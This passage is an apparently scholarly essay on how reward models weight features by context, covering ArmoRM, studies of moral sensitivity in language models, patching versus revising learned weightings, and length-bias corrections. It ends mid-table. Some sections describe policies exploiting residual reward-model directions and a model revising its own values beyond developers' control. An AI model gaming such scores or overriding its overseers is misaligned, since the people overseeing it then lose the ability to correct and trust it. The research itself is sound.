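Refusing now adds 2 points in one case and subtracts 2 in the other, although neither coefficient has changed. A generalist could describe this as constant weights for two fine features, and a holist could describe it as a variable weight for one coarse feature. Both descriptions give the same scores. The form of the value head therefore doesn't limit how the weight of refusal can vary, but the weight can differ between the two kinds of request only if the earlier layers distinguish them.

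The variation can disappear when researchers measure the model from outside. Suppose they score one refusal and one answer for each prompt, then estimate a single coefficient for refusal. If 80% of the prompts are dangerous, the coefficient is 1.2. If 20% are dangerous, it is −1.2. Neither number is correct for any of the prompts. To recover the true effects, the researchers would have to include an interaction, a term that is 1 only when a response refuses and the request is dangerous:

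score = −2 × refuses + 4 × (refuses and request is dangerous).

A regression can include only the interactions someone thought to list. Some developers have instead designed reward models in which the changing weights are visible.

### A reward model that sets weights by prompt

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. It predicts 19 ratings for each response, on qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second, smaller network, the gating network, receives the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and produces a weight for each rating. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1. The score is

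score = g₁(prompt) × r₁ + g₂(prompt) × r₂ + … + g₁₉(prompt) × r₁₉,

where r₁ to r₁₉ are the ratings after a correction for verbosity. Wang and colleagues wanted safety to count heavily for prompts that could easily elicit unsafe responses, and helpfulness to count more for mathematics problems.

A simplified version with two ratings shows why this might help. Suppose the safety rating depends only on whether a response discusses dangerous chemicals, so answers to the student and the poisoner get the same low rating.

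| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Score with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Score with weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Answers in full | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.73 |

No fixed pair of weights can rank the responses correctly for both requests, because the ratings are the same in both. A gating network that uses the first pair of weights for the poisoner and the second for the student gets both right. In the real model, the ratings also depend on the prompt, so a good safety rating could distinguish the two answers even with fixed weights.

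The developers started from an existing reward model, kept its main layers fixed, and trained a new last layer to predict the ratings in eight datasets. They then trained the gating network separately, on pairs of responses with the Bradley–Terry loss. Because most of the ratings rose with verbosity, they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each rating, which removed the correlation on a reference dataset. The multiple is the same for every prompt, even though some users need a long answer.

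The gating network can give a rating almost no weight, but it can't make a high rating count against a response, because its weights can't be negative. It therefore allows only part of what Dancy describes. It also computes the weights from the prompt alone, so all responses to a prompt receive the same weights.

On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for a standard Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters. It scored 4.4 points higher than the standard model on safety and 10.9 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on easy chat questions. ArmoRM differed from the standard model in its training data, ratings and verbosity correction as well as its gating network, so the comparison does not show how much the variable weights contributed.

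Variable weights also make it harder to find features inside the network. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, explains that no single direction in ArmoRM's hidden state corresponds to a higher score, because the direction changes with the prompt. The library provides the average of the 19 rating directions as an approximation, but *reward-lens* recommends examining them separately for detailed work.

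### A reward model that branches

A decision tree is another way to make a feature's weight depend on other features. Min Li built one on top of a reward model with 27 billion parameters, whose last layer was retrained to predict five ratings for each response: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The tree compares two responses by applying up to three tests in a row to the differences between their ratings, such as whether the first response is more helpful by at least a set amount. Each result determines the next test, and the last one gives the probability that people will prefer the first response.

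Correctness may thus affect the result on one branch and not on another. Anyone can follow the path that led to a decision, but a tree with at most three questions has no more than eight possible outputs. The tree also never receives the prompt directly, so its output can differ for the poisoner and the student only if the five predicted ratings reflect the difference between their requests, and none of those ratings measures safety.

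Li's model scored 95.4 on RewardBench in early 2025, compared with 94.3 for the reward model it started from. A version with 8 billion parameters scored 94.5, up from 93.1. As with ArmoRM, these gains could come from the added ratings data as well as the branching.

Li also used trees to compare judges. The trees for human choices and for GPT-4o both split on helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B split on verbosity first. These trees summarise which ratings best predict a judge's choices, so they do not show that the judge considers the features in that order.

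### Finding features that nobody has pointed out

ArmoRM and the decision tree start with a list of qualities that people have chosen. In ordinary life, somebody has to work out which facts matter before weighing them. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that the people who write moral test cases mostly do this in advance, by leaving out irrelevant details and using words such as "steal" and "lie", which signal what is at stake. For example, the description "a request to poison a relative" makes the relevant fact obvious, whereas a real request might ask about doses in the middle of a long message about a family dinner.

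Kilov and colleagues gave six language models 12 published moral cases. They asked the models to list the relevant features, divide 100 points among those features by importance, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. People without training in philosophy answered the same questions. A separate group of 590 people then compared pairs of answers without seeing a correct answer. A second experiment used 12 new cases with less morally loaded language and with relevant facts mixed in with irrelevant details. It also included answers from professional philosophers, and 586 people compared the answers.

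The table gives Bradley–Terry scores relative to the answers from ordinary people, which score zero. A dash means there was no statistically significant difference.

| Language model | Finding features, published cases | Finding features, new cases | Weighting, published cases | Weighting, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | – | +0.28 | – |
| o1 | +0.24 | – | +0.25 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 | – | – |
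| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 | +0.18 | −0.34 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 | – | −0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – | – | – |

A score of −0.35 means that the evaluators chose Claude's answer over the human one about 41% of the time. No model was significantly better than people at finding or weighting features in the new cases, although four had been better at finding them in the published cases. The models were not significantly worse than people at giving reasons or reaching conclusions.

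The weighting scores are hard to interpret on their own, because a model that listed the wrong features then had to weight them. The researchers also selected the best of several human answers for each case, so the models were compared with a higher standard than a typical person's answer. Philosophers did no better than other people on any of the five tasks, which might mean that they have no special skill in such cases or that the evaluators didn't recognise it. The published cases may have been in the models' training data, so the difference between the experiments may not come only from how the cases were written. The models tested are now far behind the most capable ones, so the study is better evidence about the tests than about what current models can do.

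### Stories and pictures that should not matter

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (February 2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues tested whether morally irrelevant content changes language models' moral judgments. They used 30 short stories and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A pleasant story might describe a picnic and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They removed extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might reasonably excuse someone from a duty. They placed each story before a moral question, with the word "Later" between them when the question asked what to do.

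For questions with two possible actions, they measured

P(follows the rule) / [P(follows the rule) + P(breaks the rule)].

Unpleasant stories generally lowered this probability. The largest average drop was more than 30 percentage points, for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on questions with a clearly better answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. But pleasant and neutral stories also lowered this model's probability of following the rule. The largest average effect of unpleasant stories compared with neutral ones, in any model, was a little over 10 points. Much of the 30-point drop therefore seems to come from putting any story before the question rather than from the story's unpleasantness.

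The stories also affected judgments of other people. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters called everyday actions wrong more often after an unpleasant story, by more than 20 percentage points compared with no story and more than 15 compared with a neutral one. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant increase. Images had effects of less than 2 percentage points.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and in two of them it made the effect larger. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. In one case, Qwen linked a story about a messy roommate to the later question by reasoning that the user might be in a bad mood. The model seemed to be predicting what a person would do after such an experience instead of judging what the person should do. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that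 people can disagree about what is morally irrelevant.

### Consequences, emotion and closeness

In *Contextual MoralChoice*, a dataset from March 2026, the changes to a case are ones that might matter. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started with 302 dilemmas in which each choice is between following a moral rule and breaking it. In one, the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of a gang. They created up to three new versions of each dilemma. The first states the benefit of breaking the rule explicitly, the second describes the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaces strangers with someone close, such as "your family". They kept the available actions and physical consequences the same, and measured

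shift = P(breaks the rule in the new version) − P(breaks the rule in the original).

They tested 22 language models, asking about each scenario 60 times with different question formats and answer orders. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, stating the consequences had the largest effect, followed by emotion and then closeness. Models that strongly favoured following the rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others, so testing only the original dilemmas would not have predicted how much a model would shift.

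A survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios found a different order, with closeness shifting their choices by 12.2 points, emotion by 10.5 and stated consequences by 8.3. How often a model agreed with people on the original scenarios was a poor guide to how closely its shifts matched theirs. One model based on Mistral matched the human choice in only 35% of the original scenarios, but its shifts correlated with human ones at 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for emotion. GPT-4o mini matched the human choice in 65%, but its correlations were lower, at 0.40 and 0.50.

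All the changes gave the models a reason, or a stronger impression of a reason, to break the rule. Sauter and Schirmer did not include morally irrelevant changes for comparison. Results from Shaw and colleagues suggest that some of the shift could be a reaction to the presence of added text, so the figures may overstate how much the models responded to its moral content.

Sauter and Schirmer also tried to control this sensitivity in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For each kind of change, they subtracted the hidden state for the original scenario from the one for the new version and averaged the differences, giving more weight to scenarios in which the change had made the model more willing to break the rule. They then added a multiple of the result, s, to the hidden state during new decisions:

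new hidden state = hidden state + α × s.

They rescaled the new state to the length of the original. On 32 scenarios not used to calculate s, a positive α increased the shifts, and a sufficiently negative one reduced them to zero or below. The intervention lowered scores on tests of general ability and ethics by 1 to 3 points. It changes how strongly the model reacts to, say, emotional descriptions in general, so it cannot keep the reaction where emotion draws attention to something important and remove it where emotion is a distraction.

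### Moral content or the word "morally"

Researchers can also look inside the network to find out why a judgment changes, but a component that affects moral answers may not respond to morality. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (November 2026), Liga, Yu and Magnini tested whether such a component responds to moral content, to judgments by any kind of norm, or just to the word "morally" in the prompt.

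The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a few words. "Comforting a crying child" and "mocking a crying child" differ morally, while "inspecting the tent" and "forgetting the tent" before a camping trip differ in prudence. Other pairs differed in manners, taste or the quality of evidence, or described events that were nobody's doing, such as a good or bad harvest. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227. They put the phrases into unfinished sentences, with or without the word "morally", for 14 language models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters to complete.

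In earlier tests on other phrases, they had found ten attention heads in each model that strongly affected moral answers. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier words to the current one. To measure a head's effect, they copied its output from the better version of a phrase into the worse one and recorded how much the model's answer changed. They then calculated how much of the total effect of all heads came from these ten.

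The share was about the same for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms. The ratio between the two was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. Removing these heads' output reduced the models' preference for the better version by about a fifth to a quarter, whether the norm was moral or not. It also removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios in an existing ethics test, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. The heads therefore belong to a general system for evaluation.

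By contrast, the sparse autoencoder features that had seemed to distinguish moral prompts from neutral ones mostly responded to the word "morally". They were nearly as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a phrase about right and wrong, and almost inactive when the researchers removed the word from moral phrases. Similarly, a reward model feature that seems to detect requests for help with a poisoning might be active whenever the word "poison" appears, including in the chemistry exercise.

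The models did have information about which norm was relevant. When Liga and colleagues gave them examples and asked which norm each phrase involved, the models' answers matched the human raters' for 81% to 92% of prompts. In seven of eight smaller models, removing or replacing the direction that carried this information weakened moral judgments by 2% to 11% and affected other judgments less. Moral content therefore has some separate influence, but it is small compared with that of the shared heads.

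These results come from short phrases and from models completing sentences outside a conversation. When the models had to choose between two labeled options, removing the heads had a clear effect in only about half of the models. None of the models had a value head, so the study doesn't establish that reward models work the same way.

### Deciding which changes should count

Agreement with people is the easiest standard to measure, but people are also influenced by things that shouldn't matter. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which pleasant smells made shoppers more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made people less so, and a language model that reproduced human shifts exactly would reproduce these too. A better standard is whether the change gives a reason for a different judgment, as a plan to poison someone gives a reason to refuse. A foul smell earlier in the day doesn't justify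 abandoning the victim of an accident. Adding "morally" to a sentence doesn't justify a different judgment either, because it doesn't change what happened.

By this standard, many of the shifts in *Contextual MoralChoice* are hard to classify. If breaking a rule would save lives in both versions of a dilemma, stating this more explicitly or describing the victims' screams adds little or no new reason to break it. The resulting shift is an error if the model had already given those lives their proper weight and an improvement if it had overlooked them, but we can't determine which from the shift's size. Replacing a stranger with a family member does change the facts, but moral theories disagree about whether it justifies breaking a rule. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that how sensitive a system should be may depend on its role, since a legal system might need to apply rules strictly while a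 personal assistant might reflect its user's relationships.

Researchers can test a model's consistency without settling these disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that holism seems to presuppose that the same consideration can occur in more than one case, and a holist will usually point to something specific in the situation that explains why its effect changed. If a homework context makes refusal wrong, it should have the same effect in similar exercises, unless another relevant difference explains the exception. A researcher could keep the homework context and replace "cyanide" with a less alarming chemical, then keep "cyanide" and replace the homework with a plan to harm someone. The reward model's preference for refusing should stay the same in the first test and change in the second. A model could still be consistently wrong, for example by always judging more harshly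 after an unpleasant story, so someone also has to decide whether the circumstance it responds to is a good reason to judge differently.

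## The difference between revising a weighting and patching it

Suppose a reward model scores a refusal above a helpful answer to the chemistry exercise because the exercise contains the word "cyanide". The developers could add 2 points to every helpful answer when the prompt mentions homework. They could also retrain the model until the word alone no longer counts as a sign of danger. Or they could look at the model's other scores. If it scores the helpful answer above the refusal when the same exercise is about a less alarming chemical, that is a reason to change how it scores the cyanide version.

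Adding points for homework is a patch, which corrects a trained model's scores or internal states without changing what the model learned. Retraining aims at a revision, which changes the learned weighting itself. Changing the judgment about cyanide because of the judgment about the other chemical would be a revision from within, which is based on the model's own other judgments or stated principles. Any of these could raise one helpful answer's score by 2 points, so developers can't tell from that answer alone which kind of correction they made.

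### Two senses of "within"

"Within" can mean inside the network or inside the model's own grounds for judging, and a revision from within requires the second. Suppose researchers find a direction in the hidden state that tracks the word "cyanide" and delete it. The deletion happens inside the network, but it isn't a revision from within, because the researchers chose what to delete and the model's other judgments had no influence on the choice. The same procedure would work just as well on a direction that tracks whether the user intends harm.

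A correction can also be based on a model's own judgments and leave its parameters unchanged. For example, a language model that judges by written criteria may rewrite one criterion because it conflicts with the model's verdict on a particular case.

Deletion is hard to classify even as a patch. If h is the hidden state at the last layer, u is the list of the value head's coefficients and d is a direction of length 1, then

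u · (h − (h·d)d) = (u − (u·d)d) · h.

Each response gets the same score whether we edit the hidden state (left side) or the value head (right side). At this layer, we can therefore describe the correction as either a patch on the hidden state or a small revision of the coefficients. Neither edit changes how the earlier layers encode the word.

### Four tests of a correction

A patch corrects a reward model's scores without changing its learned weighting, so developers can switch the correction off and get the old scores back. The difference between a patch and a revision matters even when the corrected scores are good. A policy trained against a patched model would turn out the same as one trained against a revised model if both models gave the same score to every possible response, but nobody can check them all. Any later training of the patched model would also start from the old weighting.

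Developers can also ask whether the change affects new cases where the same reason applies and leaves other cases alone. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for every 100 extra words of advice, even when the words are padding, and the developers respond by subtracting 0.5 points per 100 words from every score.

| Response | Learned effect of 100 extra words | With the penalty | Intended effect |
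|---|---|---|---|
| Advice padded with repetition | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed report that the user asked for | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Reply to "what time is it in Tokyo?" | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

The penalty fixes the padded advice, but it also removes credit for the detail a user requested in the report. The correction was made because padding wastes the reader's time, and that reason doesn't apply to requested detail.

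A correction that looks successful in an audit may fail when developers optimise a policy against the score. Suppose that length adds 2 points through one direction in the reward model's hidden state and 1 point through another, and that the second direction is rarely active in the audit examples. If researchers delete the first direction, the model will look almost unbiased on those examples, but a policy that learns to activate the second can still gain a point.

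Finally, does the correction follow from other things the model judges or accepts? In the chemistry case, the developers could point to the model's preference for answering the exercise about the other chemical. If they had made the correction because they wanted more answers and fewer refusals, it might have been just as good, but it would have been based only on their own preference.

The table applies three of these questions to four common kinds of correction. It omits the question about optimisation because, for all four, developers have to train a policy to answer it.

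| Correction | Has the learned weighting changed? | Does it reach the right cases? | Does it follow from the model's own judgments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | No | Only if extra length deserves the same adjustment everywhere | No |
| Deleted direction | Not in the layers that encode the feature | Only if the feature should never count | No |
| Retraining on corrected labels | Yes, but old components may remain | Depends on the examples | Only if those judgments supplied the labels |
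| Judge that rewrites its criteria after a counterexample | In the text, but not in the network | Depends on the new wording and on whether the judge follows it | Yes, if it accepts the counterexample |

A judge might have the criterion "prefer the shorter answer". When one of two answers to a request for a detailed report is only two sentences long, the judge prefers the longer one, so it changes the criterion to "prefer the shorter of two answers that cover the request equally well". The new wording explains both the old verdicts and the exception. Researchers would still have to measure whether the judge's later verdicts depend on length in the way the new criterion describes.

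### Training that leaves old components in place

Retraining can change what a network has learned much less than its behaviour suggests. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined such a case in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-2 medium, an early and small language model. They trained a probe to distinguish toxic comments from others, then looked for MLP neurons whose output pointed in a similar direction to the probe's. Several of these neurons made insults or obscenities more likely.

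They then used direct preference optimization to train the model on pairs of continuations, one toxic and one not. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text, an automated toxicity rating fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the model's parameters hardly changed, including those that determine what the toxic neurons output when active. The cosine similarity between the old and new parameters, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was above 0.99 throughout the network. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the hidden state so that it activated the toxic neurons less. The training left these neurons intact, and the researchers were able to restore the original toxicity.

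They also tried a patch on the untrained model. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last hidden state lowered the toxicity rating to 0.245 and reduced the model's ability to predict ordinary text about as much as training did. The trained model's rating was 0.208, and no one could tell from the two ratings alone that one came from a patch and the other from training.

The surviving neurons help to produce toxic words, but a model can retain an ability without being inclined to use it, so their survival does not prove that the model still favoured toxic language. A reward model needs some representation of insults to penalise them. Whether a model favours toxic language depends on which situations activate these neurons and what effect they then have. Training did change that for the test prompts, but other inputs may still activate the neurons.

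Lee and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the KL penalty explains why the changes were so small and so widely spread. Their experiment covers one training method and one language model with no value head, so it shows that training can work around old components but not how often this happens in reward models.

### Similar behaviour with different internal changes

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (June 2026), Sinha, Garg and colleagues compared six methods of preference training. They trained three language models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, on versions of UltraFeedback. The methods included direct preference optimization (DPO); KTO, which learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs; and ORPO, which combines a preference term with ordinary training on good examples.

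They trained a probe to tell preferred responses from rejected ones, using the difference between the models' hidden states for the two. The more often the probe is right, the more sharply the network separates the two kinds of response. The table compares the probe's accuracy with the models' average scores on MT-Bench, where another language model grades answers to a range of requests.

| Training | Llama 3.2 score | Qwen3 score | Separation of preferred and rejected responses |
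|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the public version | 6.33 | 7.35 | – |
| KTO | 6.31 | 7.28 | sharper |
| DPO | 6.45 | 7.39 | less sharp |
| ORPO | 2.12 | 5.41 | less sharp |

KTO and DPO produced nearly the same scores but opposite changes inside the network. Sinha and colleagues also trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns features from two models at once, to see which features both models share and how they differ. DPO changed the direction of many shared features, while ORPO weakened many. KTO kept most of the old features and added some that helped separate the responses.

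MT-Bench may be too coarse to register what the training changed, which would explain the similar scores. KTO and DPO left both models within 0.12 points of where they had started. The internal results are also limited, because a working probe doesn't show that the model's choices depend on what it detects. Sinha and colleagues call their analysis "diagnostic rather than causal". The pattern also varied between models, and ORPO barely changed the score of the third one, SmolLM3. The study gives developers a reason to examine a model's internals before calling a correction a revision, but the separation it measured isn't enough by itself to tell a revision from a patch.

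### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have long had an account of how people can revise a judgment on grounds they already hold. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, describes it in an essay on what he calls "human-like philosophy". We start with intuitive verdicts about cases and a principle meant to explain them, then test the principle on further cases. When a verdict conflicts with the principle, we may change either. Intuitions have considerable but not unlimited weight, and a principle gains support from being simple and appealing as well as from matching the verdicts. The aim is reflective equilibrium, in which verdicts and principles fit together as well as possible.

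In the chemistry case, a judge might refuse the exercise about cyanide, answer the one about the other chemical, and accept the principle that it should refuse only when an answer would help someone do harm. If neither answer would help anyone do harm, the refusal conflicts with the principle and with the other verdict. Giving up the refusal would resolve the conflict with the smallest change to the judge's views. The judge could instead keep the refusal and weaken the principle, but it would need to explain what else is different about cyanide.

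Carlsmith thinks AI systems will need something like this because they will constantly encounter cases unlike those in their training data. He sees much of philosophy as working out how to extend a concept to unfamiliar cases, which sometimes means revising judgments about familiar ones, as when someone who thought eating meat was fine concludes that it is wrong. He doubts that there is always one correct extension, which is why he writes of "human-like" rather than "correct" philosophy. People who ask whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable, for example, may be able to extend their existing values in several ways and still care a great deal which one they choose. He expects advanced systems to become capable of this kind of philosophy, and thinks getting them to actually reason this way is the harder problem.

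### Guarini's network for moral cases

The small neural networks that philosophers have trained on moral cases suggest how a similarity between cases could change a verdict. Dancy had proposed that such networks might learn to tell right from wrong without general principles. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, trained a network with 24 hidden units to classify cases as permissible or impermissible. In each case, such as "Jill kills Jack to make money", Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, usually with a motive, a consequence or both.

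Some cases imitate an argument by Judith Jarvis Thomson. In it, you wake up connected to a violinist who will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson argued that if you may walk away, a woman who is pregnant as a result of rape may have an abortion. Guarini trained the network on the verdicts of someone who disagrees and thinks that letting a person die is permissible when it frees someone from an imposed burden, but killing for the same result is not.

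These two cases differ in one feature. In the contrast-case method, someone compares such a pair and asks whether that feature justifies the different verdicts. If it does not, one of the verdicts has to change. Guarini's network may explain why the comparison can persuade even someone who was confident of both verdicts.

Guarini looked at a case in which Jill kills Jack to be free of an imposed burden and, as a result, avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified it as impermissible, as it had learned to. Guarini then measured how far the case's hidden state was from the centre of each group of cases, adjusting for each group's spread, and found that it was closer to the permissible cases. Features such as escaping a burden had often occurred in permissible cases, so they moved the hidden state toward that group. The connections from the hidden units to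 the output then gave killing enough weight to outweigh those features.

A person in a similar condition might feel that the two cases are alike without being able to say why. According to Guarini, it is incoherent to admit that two cases are alike in the ways that matter but treat them differently without citing a difference that would justify it. The network can't detect this incoherence because it can't state reasons or compare its own verdicts, so a separate process would have to read its hidden states and do the reflecting.

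A reward model has a similar structure, with the value head in place of the output connections. It might represent the two chemistry exercises as nearly identical and still score refusals of them very differently. Researchers could check this, and if it were true, the model's representation would be grounds for the revision. But Guarini's network is tiny, its cases follow a fixed template, and he chose the verdicts it learned, so it illustrates the idea but isn't evidence that reward models work this way.

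He also argues that nobody can reflect on all their judgments at once. With 100 cases, there are a million comparisons of the form "this case is more like that one than like the other". Checking them all for consistency with a truth table would take 2 to the power of 1,000,000 steps. People compare a few cases at a time, and someone asking a language model to reflect on its judgments would also have to choose which cases to show it.

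### Chang's objection to later corrections

Ruth Chang, a philosopher of law at Oxford, doubts that correcting a system after it has been designed can be enough. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that, in a February 2025 lecture, Chang described regulation and methods such as RLHF as "ad hoc guardrails" that can't prevent developers from building a misaligned system in the first place. She traces the fault to two assumptions about value.

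Something measurable can stand in for a value in many situations. For example, a hiring algorithm might look for applicants whose CVs resemble those of current employees. This may work for a while, but it gives low scores to good applicants who differ from those employees. If the company adds points for those applicants, the algorithm still measures resemblance.

The other assumption is that two options must either be equal or one must be better than the other. Chang argues that options can also be "on a par". A career in law and a career in philosophy may each be better in some ways, without being equal or either being better overall. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary would make law the better choice, but many people would still not consider it better. A reward model cannot represent this. If both careers score 3.0 and the higher salary adds 0.1, law scores higher. Changing the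 weights cannot help, because two scores are always either equal or one is larger. Cheng notes that Chang's criticism extends to developers who assign weights to several criteria and adjust them until the outputs look acceptable. It therefore applies to revisions as well as patches.

Chang wants the design itself to change. Her team is developing a "Parity Model" that identifies hard choices and hands them to people. The main example in Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* is a recruitment system that would ask a hiring committee which values matter most, then use the answer in later decisions. The project was planned for one year with toy models, so it offers little evidence yet about large systems. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she predicts that the present course will definitely lead to misalignment.

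Her point about parity identifies a real limit of single scores. A developer could treat any score gap below 0.5 as undecided, but that would also include small, clear differences, such as one typo in otherwise identical answers. Many errors in a weighting involve no hard choice, however. If a reward model gives points for padding, developers can correct that without settling how to compare two careers.

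### Objections to revision from within

Revising a weighting differs from patching it in what the change depends on, not in where the grounds for the change originally came from. Someone might object that training produced the model's other judgments and developers wrote its principles, so a revision based on them is only a delayed form of outside correction. But people also get their values from parents and teachers, and we still distinguish between a person who changes their mind for a reason and one who complies with an order.

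Researchers could test whether a judge revises its weighting on its own grounds by comparing two versions of it. One answers an exercise about a less alarming chemical but refuses a similar one about cyanide, while the other refuses both. The researchers point out to each version that the exercises are alike. Only the first has a conflict to resolve, so if both start answering questions about cyanide, they are probably just responding to what the researchers seem to want.

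A more serious worry is that self-revision can entrench a mistake. The judge with conflicting verdicts could become consistent by refusing both exercises, because coherence requires it to treat like cases alike but doesn't determine which verdict should change. If most of its judgments share an error, reflection will tend to protect the error, because a correct verdict will look like the exception. The recent reward models that Fein and colleagues audited generally preferred direct answers to hedged ones, even when both were wrong. A model with that preference might have few judgments that could reveal the problem, and would need a label or an argument from someone else. A revision can therefore follow from a model's other judgments and still be wrong, so developers would need to check it on new cases. Outside correction can also entrench a mistake when the people who supply it are wrong.

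Another argument for outside correction is that it keeps people in charge. Developers know what a length penalty does, and they can remove it if it causes trouble. A model that revises its own weighting may reach conclusions they didn't expect and can't easily reverse. Carlsmith shares some of this concern and thinks developers should first aim for systems that follow instructions. He also thinks a system that is unsure how to extend a concept can often just ask. A system doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to recognise that the most dangerous behaviour, such as killing people or lying about its motives, is wrong.

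A model could revise its weighting from within and still need permission to act on its conclusions. A judge could propose a new criterion, cite the cases that led to it and wait for its developers to approve it. They could base their decision on the judge's reasons as well as its scores.

This arrangement works less well when people can't evaluate the cases themselves. Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. A superintelligent system could influence people in ways they don't understand, so they could not label each new method as manipulative or harmless. If they asked the system, its answers might also be manipulative. In his view, even fairly minimal safety would then require a system that extends the concept of manipulation to these cases in a way people would endorse, and is disposed to act accordingly.

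## Correcting a finished reward model

Developers often discover a bias only after they have trained a reward model. Retraining takes new data and computing time, so researchers have developed patches that leave the trained parameters unchanged. A patch can change the score, the hidden state just before the value head, or features and neurons in earlier layers.

### Adjusting the score

The simplest patch is a length penalty:

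corrected score = score − α × number of characters.

Researchers often set α to 0.001, which lowers a response's score by one point for every 1,000 extra characters. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues measured an average gap between good and bad responses of 10.7 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 2.8 for AllenAI's model, so the same penalty is almost four times as large relative to the gap for AllenAI's model.

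In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) estimate the correction from the reward model's own scores instead. They treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias at a given length by fitting a line to the scores of responses of similar length, giving more weight to the closest ones, and then subtract this estimate from the score. Suppose responses of about 500 characters average 1.0 and those of about 1,500 characters average 2.5. A long response that scored 3.0 then drops to 0.5 and a short one that scored 2.0 drops to 1.0, so the short one now ranks higher.

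This method needs a large batch of scored responses but no human labels, and it can process 300,000 responses in 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, it raised the average RewardBench score by 3.11 points, with larger gains for models that had a stronger length bias. Huang and colleagues fitted the trend to the benchmark's own responses, so a developer with a different mix of responses would need to refit it.

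The method assumes that long answers are no better than short ones on average. If they are better, the fitted trend includes some of that difference in quality. In the earlier example with 200 answers, long answers scored 1.7 points more on average, but only 0.5 of that came from length. Subtracting all 1.7 points would put a long correct answer 1.2 points below a short correct one, whereas subtracting only the 0.5 would make them equal.

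Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested both adjustments on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect responses written in different styles. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, the styles match in the Normal split, and the incorrect response has the more elaborate style in the Hard split. A model unaffected by style would do about equally well on all three. The table gives the accuracy of two small reward models, GRM and FsfairX.

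| Correction | GRM Easy | GRM Normal | GRM Hard | FsfairX Easy | FsfairX Normal | FsfairX Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| Length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| Fitted length trend | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |

The fitted trend almost removed GRM's dependence on style, but it reversed FsfairX's. The corrected FsfairX did 20 points better when the wrong response had the elaborate style than when the correct response had it.

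### Deleting a direction

A patch can also act on the hidden state h just before the value head. Fein and colleagues, whose audit found the biases in length, hedging and answer order, make a probe p by subtracting the average hidden state of responses that lack a feature from that of responses that have it, then scaling the result to length 1. They then delete this direction from every hidden state:

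h′ = h − (p·h)p.

Suppose the hidden state has only two positions. Long answers average (4, 2), and short answers to the same questions average (1, −2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so p is (0.6, 0.8). For the long answers, p·h is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, and

h′ = (4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2).

For the short answers, p·h is −1, and h′ is again (1.6, −1.2). If the value head's coefficients are (1, 0.5), the long answers score 5 on average before the deletion and the short ones score 0, and both average 1 afterwards.

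To build the probes, Fein and colleagues set aside 500 questions from each of three datasets and 1,172 from a fourth. They contrasted long and short correct solutions to the same mathematics problems for length, and hedged and direct versions of the same answer for hedging. The table shows how many points of accuracy each reward model gained or lost when the correct answer was expanded or hedged.

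| Reward model | Expanded, before deletion | Expanded, after | Hedged, before deletion | Hedged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | −9.4 | +3.6 |
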